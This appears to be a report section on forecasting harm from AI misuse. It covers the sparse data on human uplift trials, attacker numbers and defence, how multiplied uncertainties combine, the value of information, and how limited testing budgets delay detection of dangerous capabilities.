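Anyone with access to a new AI model can test its capability within days, but no comparable test measures how many criminals will use it, how often they will attempt crimes with it, or how much more effective it will make them. A forecast of harm multiplies these quantities together, so once the errors in the untested quantities dominate, more accurate capability tests hardly improve the forecast.

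### Which links have data

| Link | Public measurements | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Many: dozens of benchmarks, repeated on new models | Social engineering, coordination, defended targets |
| Uplift to people | Few trials, mostly in biology | Hacking, skilled attackers |
| Number of attackers and attempts | Almost none | Failed and undetected attempts |
| Defence | Partial: some data on detection and on how fast users install fixes | How defenders respond to AI, success rates by type of defender |
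| Harm | Partial: reported losses and incidents | Unreported losses, AI's share |

Trials of uplift, meaning how much language models help people with harmful tasks, are fewer and weaker than they appear in the table. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public evaluations. Eight concern biological, chemical or similar weapons, and one concerns hacking. Four report no numerical result, four don't give the number of participants, and only one released its data.

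The laboratory trial with 153 novices was a large improvement, and a second study from the same month covers work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several leading models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, yet the laboratory trial found no significant effect. Whether a forecaster should use an uplift factor of 3.5 or one close to 1 depends on how much of the attack happens at a laboratory bench.

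### Cost, secrecy and delay

Detecting small effects requires large trials. If 5% of novices succeed at a task unaided, the standard formula gives about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 10%. Detecting a rise to 25% takes only 46 per group. Vaccaro and colleagues want a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter limit on false alarms, 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. To detect a doubling under both standards, a trial would need nearly 1,100 people per group, or 14 times as many participants as the laboratory trial had.

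*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), by contrast, concludes that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, and should not aim for statistical power. It bases this on trying out a protocol on volunteers. Such descriptions can show a modeller which step stops most novices. But the modeller also needs a numerical estimate with a range, and even an underpowered trial provides one.

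Cost is becoming a problem for capability tests too. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes timing people on every new benchmark as increasingly impractical. It estimates each task's difficulty from which models pass it, then converts that difficulty into an estimate of how long the task would take a person. This saves money, but the conversion still depends on a limited set of human timings.

Attackers keep their numbers and methods secret. Murray and colleagues point out that the information attackers do reveal is usually about successful attacks, but calculating a success rate also requires data on failures. Victims stay quiet to protect their reputations, and they can report only the attacks they notice. Some experiments are impossible regardless of budget, such as a realistic trial of how much AI helps elite state spies.

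Companies already hold some of the missing data. Google's threat analysts, for example, have records of attempted AI use in cyberattacks. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted a neutral body, similar to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to collect such records. NASA's system began because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. Pooling existing records would probably be cheaper than any new trial, but it would still miss undetected attacks.

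Publication delays make the available data less useful. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. If time horizons double every four months, they grew almost threefold in those six months.

### Losing the comparison without AI

Measuring uplift requires people who work without AI, and they are getting harder to find. METR found in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 19% slower. In August it began a larger experiment that eventually included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

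By February 2026, METR no longer trusted the results (METR, 2026). More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, though some of the refusals may be explained by METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they wouldn't want to do them without AI. In the raw data, developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger.

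Selection of this kind can hide most of an effect. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on three fifths of a developer's work and 70% on the rest. The average saving is 34%, but if developers keep every task in the second group out of the experiment, it will measure a saving of only 10%. A trial of AI-assisted hacking would have to recruit from a similar population.

Another problem arises when people in the control group use AI anyway. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that participants can use commercial AI tools after hours. If a share c of the control group gets the full benefit of AI, and the true uplift is U, then

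measured uplift = U / (1 + c × (U − 1))

If a fifth of the control group uses AI, a true uplift of 2 appears as 1.7 and a true uplift of 5 appears as 2.8. If half of the group uses it, those uplifts appear as 1.3 and 1.7. The bias is largest for the most dangerous models, making them look much like the others.

The control group could instead use last year's AI. Such a trial would be easier to recruit for, and a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it adds to those already available. But small gains can compound into a large one. If ten releases each add 20% to people's ability, together they multiply it by 6.2, although no single trial would have looked alarming. A forecaster can recover the total by multiplying the results. If each of the ten results is accurate to within a factor of 1.3 and the errors are independent, the total is accurate to within a factor of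 about 2.3.

### How uncertainty multiplies

Suppose a forecast is the product of five variables, and the forecaster knows each to within a factor of 3. That means a 95% interval from one third of the estimate to three times the estimate. Multiplying variables adds their logarithms, and independent errors add as squares, so if kᵢ is the factor for each variable, the factor K for the total is given by

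(ln K)² = (ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + … + (ln k₅)²

If five independent inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 3, the combined uncertainty factor K is 3^√5, or about 12. A central estimate of $100 million a year would then have an interval from about $9 million to $1.2 billion.

This is much better than the worst case, because independent errors partly cancel. In the worst case, all five errors move together and K is 3⁵, or 243. That could happen if the same experts overrate AI's usefulness at every step, or if the steps share a cause that the model leaves out. Even a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of errors raises K to 27.

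If researchers measure one of the five variables exactly and the errors are independent, K falls only from 12 to 9. When capability is one of the five, even a perfect capability test could not reduce K further. Correlated errors make a measurement more valuable, because a surprise in one variable is also evidence about the others. With the correlation of 0.2, measuring one variable exactly reduces K from 27 to 14, if the forecaster knows about the correlation and uses it to revise the estimates of the other four.

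### Which measurement is worth paying for

The five variables are rarely equally uncertain. A forecaster might know the number of attackers only to within a factor of 30 and each of the other four variables to within a factor of 3, with independent errors.

| What researchers measure | Total known to within a factor of |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 57 |
| One of the four better-known variables, exactly | 49 |
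| All four better-known variables, exactly | 30 |
| Number of attackers, narrowed from 30 to 10 | 24 |
| Number of attackers, exactly | 9 |

A rough count of attackers would improve this forecast more than perfect knowledge of every other variable. Because the errors add as squares, the number of attackers accounts for 71% of the forecast's variance on the logarithmic scale.

Uncertainty about the number of attackers also raises the expected loss, because very high numbers add more to the average than very low ones subtract. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average loss is more than eight times the median. Measuring the number of attackers would lower the expected loss about four times out of five and otherwise raise it, sometimes enormously. A lower estimate after a good study is therefore not evidence that the earlier forecast was alarmist.

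Reducing uncertainty is worth money only if it could change a decision. Economists define the value of information as the expected benefit of deciding after a measurement instead of before it. Suppose the yearly loss is equally likely to be $10 million or $90 million, and a safeguard that costs $15 million a year would prevent half of it. Buying the safeguard without further study saves $25 million on average, for a net gain of $10 million. If a study revealed the true loss first, the buyer would pay for the safeguard only if the loss were $90 million. The net gain would be $30 million half the time and nothing otherwise, or $15 million on average. The study is therefore worth up to $5 million for each year the decision lasts.

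If the safeguard cost only $4 million, it would be worth buying in both cases, so the study would be worth nothing even though the loss would be just as uncertain. Forecasters should therefore start from the decision when choosing what to measure.

In SaferAI's nine cyber models, the four main variables contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so no single poorly known variable, such as the number of attackers, dominated. When variables matter equally, it makes sense to measure the easiest one first. But LLM estimators supplied most of the ranges behind this result, and their ranges for quantities may be too narrow. If they understated the uncertainty about the number of attackers in particular, measuring that number would reduce the overall uncertainty more than the models indicate.

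### Why records of losses can't fill the gap

Adjusting the model until its total matches the recorded losses cannot replace measuring the intermediate variables, because many combinations of their values give the same total. Statisticians call such variables non-identifiable, meaning that even perfect data on the outcome could not determine them. In the two invented worlds below, attackers succeed equally often and cause the same damage.

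| | Many weak attackers | Few strong attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 20 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 50% |
| Successful attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Loss per success | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Yearly loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss if police stop ten attackers | $9.9 million | $5 million |
| Loss if 100 similar attackers join | $11 million | $60 million |
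| Loss if AI makes success ten times as likely, up to 100% | $100 million | $20 million |

An insurer with complete records of successful attacks and losses could not tell these worlds apart. Yet arrests work well in one and hardly at all in the other, and growing AI capability adds nine times as much to yearly losses in the first world as in the second. A model that fits today's losses perfectly can therefore be badly wrong about the value of a safeguard and about next year's losses.

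Data on the total help a little. In the example with five variables that are each uncertain by a factor of 3, learning the exact total would narrow each one only to a factor of 2.7. The total is more informative about a variable that is much more uncertain than the rest. If the number of attackers were instead uncertain by a factor of 30, learning the exact total would narrow it to a factor of about 6. But nobody knows the total exactly, and AI's share of it is even less certain.

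To distinguish the two worlds above, forecasters need either an event that changes one variable and leaves the others alone, or a count of failed attempts. More years of the same records would not be enough, because every variable can change from year to year. If police arrest ten groups and losses fall by half within weeks, there were probably few attackers. If an AI company blocks a group of accounts and attacks continue at the same rate, those accounts contributed little to the attacks or their owners found another model. A count of failed attempts would be 9,900 a year in one world and 100 in the other.

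### How a testing budget delays warnings

Capability has the best data of any link, but a limited budget can still delay the discovery that a model has become dangerous. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates this delay. It extends a theoretical model from *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), which relates the level of danger that testers look for to their chance of detecting it.

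Bova begins with METR's original trend, in which time horizons double every seven months, and predicts how often AI systems will succeed at tasks of each length from 2025 to 2030. Let x be the difficulty of a task, measured as the base-2 logarithm of the seconds a person needs. Each extra unit of x then doubles the task's length. The cost of one attempt is

c(x) = 2^(x/d)

where d is the number of units that doubles the cost. METR's data give a d of about 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long costs about twice as much to test.

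A full evaluation samples tasks evenly between a lower difficulty b, where the system succeeds 90% of the time, and an upper difficulty u, where it succeeds 10% of the time. With r tasks per unit of difficulty, the total cost is

C = r × d × (2^(u/d) − 2^(b/d)) / ln 2

If the budget R is smaller than C, the testers drop the hardest tasks first. Setting the cost equal to R gives the new upper limit:

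u_new = d × log₂(R × ln 2 / (r × d) + 2^(b/d))

Suppose that d is 1 and the full range covers eight doublings of task length, centred on the 50% time horizon.

| Share of the full budget | Length of the hardest tasks | System's success rate on them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 × the time horizon | 10% |
| 50% | 8 × | 16% |
| 10% | 1.7 × | 40% |
| 1% | 0.2 × | 77% |

Half of an evaluation's budget goes to tasks in the longest doubling of task length, so a first budget cut does little harm to the measurement. But the cost of a full evaluation doubles whenever the system's time horizon does. If the horizon doubles every seven months, an evaluation becomes 11 times as expensive in two years. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it becomes about 100 times as expensive. In that case, a budget that covers a full evaluation today would cover about 1% of one in two years, and it would include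 no tasks that the system usually fails. Falling prices for AI computing would offset some of the increase.

Bova compares two ways of deciding whether a system has crossed a threshold of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 291 hours, of human work. One fits METR's logistic curve to the results. The other adds up success rates at each level of difficulty, giving harder levels more weight, which Bova considers close to how testers usually judge a benchmark score. The logistic method detected the crossing at about the right time even with large budget cuts. The weighted score did so only with a nearly full budget. With smaller budgets, it detected the crossing late, and in a growing share of simulations it missed the crossing entirely. Dropping hard tasks removes the points they carry, so the score can stay below the threshold after the system has passed it.

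Bova calculates the median delay only among simulations in which detection eventually happens, so it leaves out the worst failures. The result for the logistic method is also somewhat optimistic, because the simulated systems follow exactly the kind of curve that the method fits and all have the same slope, while the slopes in METR's data vary considerably. METR's difficulties in 2026 show how much the assumed curve can matter for real systems. The simulation is still a good reason to record each task's difficulty, which costs little and makes a cheap evaluation more informative.

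### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to make a few human trials go further. They measure uplift as a ratio U, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. Researchers would then use past trials to fit a regression, a formula that predicts U from the AI model's scores on several benchmarks:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is how much the predicted uplift changes with that score. When a new minor version of a model comes out, researchers would use its benchmark scores to forecast uplift within days. They would run new trials only as spot checks, or when the forecast exceeds a threshold set in advance. The predictors could differ by threat, such as biology exams for one and exploit-writing tests for another.

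Little data is available to fit such a formula. The nine evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list contain nine uplift ratios, seven of them from Anthropic. Three of those seven are for reconstructing a virus: 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. A regression with two benchmarks and a constant can fit any three such points exactly, even if neither benchmark is related to uplift.

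The ratios are also noisy. Two trials of what appears to be the same task, drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon, gave Sonnet 3.7 ratios of 2.1 and 1.5. That 40% gap is far larger than the 8% difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 in the virus trial. The participants or the grading may have differed, which a formula based only on benchmark scores can't account for.

The ratio is unreliable in small trials. If nobody in the control group succeeds, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the AI has given people an entirely new ability. But if 5% of people can do the task unaided, a control group of eight has a 66% chance of containing no successes, and one lucky success with AI would then trigger the most serious warning.

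Zhang and colleagues' study directly tests how benchmark scores relate to uplift, because the novices worked on the benchmarks themselves. With the same set of models available, the uplift ratio was 5.4 on the Virology Capabilities Test and 4.0 on a test about human pathogens. It was 0.9 on a long virology design task, probably because everyone received the key research paper at the start. The models' own scores poorly predicted how well novices did with them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% alone, while novices using them scored 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the models averaged 11% alone, while novices with AI scored 28%.

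Novices often did worse than the models because they didn't make full use of them, and those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. If users learn to trust a good model, uplift on the molecular biology test could nearly double with no change in any benchmark score. A formula fitted to data from novices in 2025 would not predict that increase.

The formula may also fail when a new kind of model arrives. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studied a related problem, predicting a model's capability from transcripts of its work on tests that are now too easy. Its most successful method compared transcripts in pairs, and the error did not grow as the new model moved further ahead of the reference models. But reasoning models changed the relationship between transcripts and capability in a way the method could not capture. Predictions of human uplift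 are unlikely to be more stable, because they add another uncertain step.

The proposal is therefore most promising for its stated purpose of assessing small updates to a model that researchers have already tested with people. A major new generation of models needs a new trial. The spot checks should include some models chosen at random, because an error that makes the forecast too low can keep it below the threshold and go unnoticed.

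### How much detail to include

With data this sparse, adding detail to a risk model can make it worse. Error propagation shows why the workshop participants distrusted finer models. Suppose experts can estimate a variable directly to within a factor of 3. If the modeller instead calculates it as the product of four parts, each part must be known to within a factor of about 1.7 to match that accuracy, assuming independent errors. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the true uncertainty is a factor of 9, but a model that assumes independence will still give a factor of 3.

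The best argument for an explicit model is that it shows researchers what to measure. Someone who estimates the yearly loss directly, to within a factor of 57, cannot tell that most of the uncertainty comes from the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues publish specific numbers partly so that other experts can identify exactly where they disagree. Jackson and colleagues add that building a model exposes missing evidence before anyone assigns numbers to the model.

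Both arguments are compatible with a model that has four or five variables and ranges wide enough to reflect the real uncertainty. The ranges deserve as much care as the central estimates. If experts report that a variable is uncertain by a factor of 3 when it is really uncertain by a factor of 30, the model will make it look no more important than the others, and researchers may spend their budget measuring something else.
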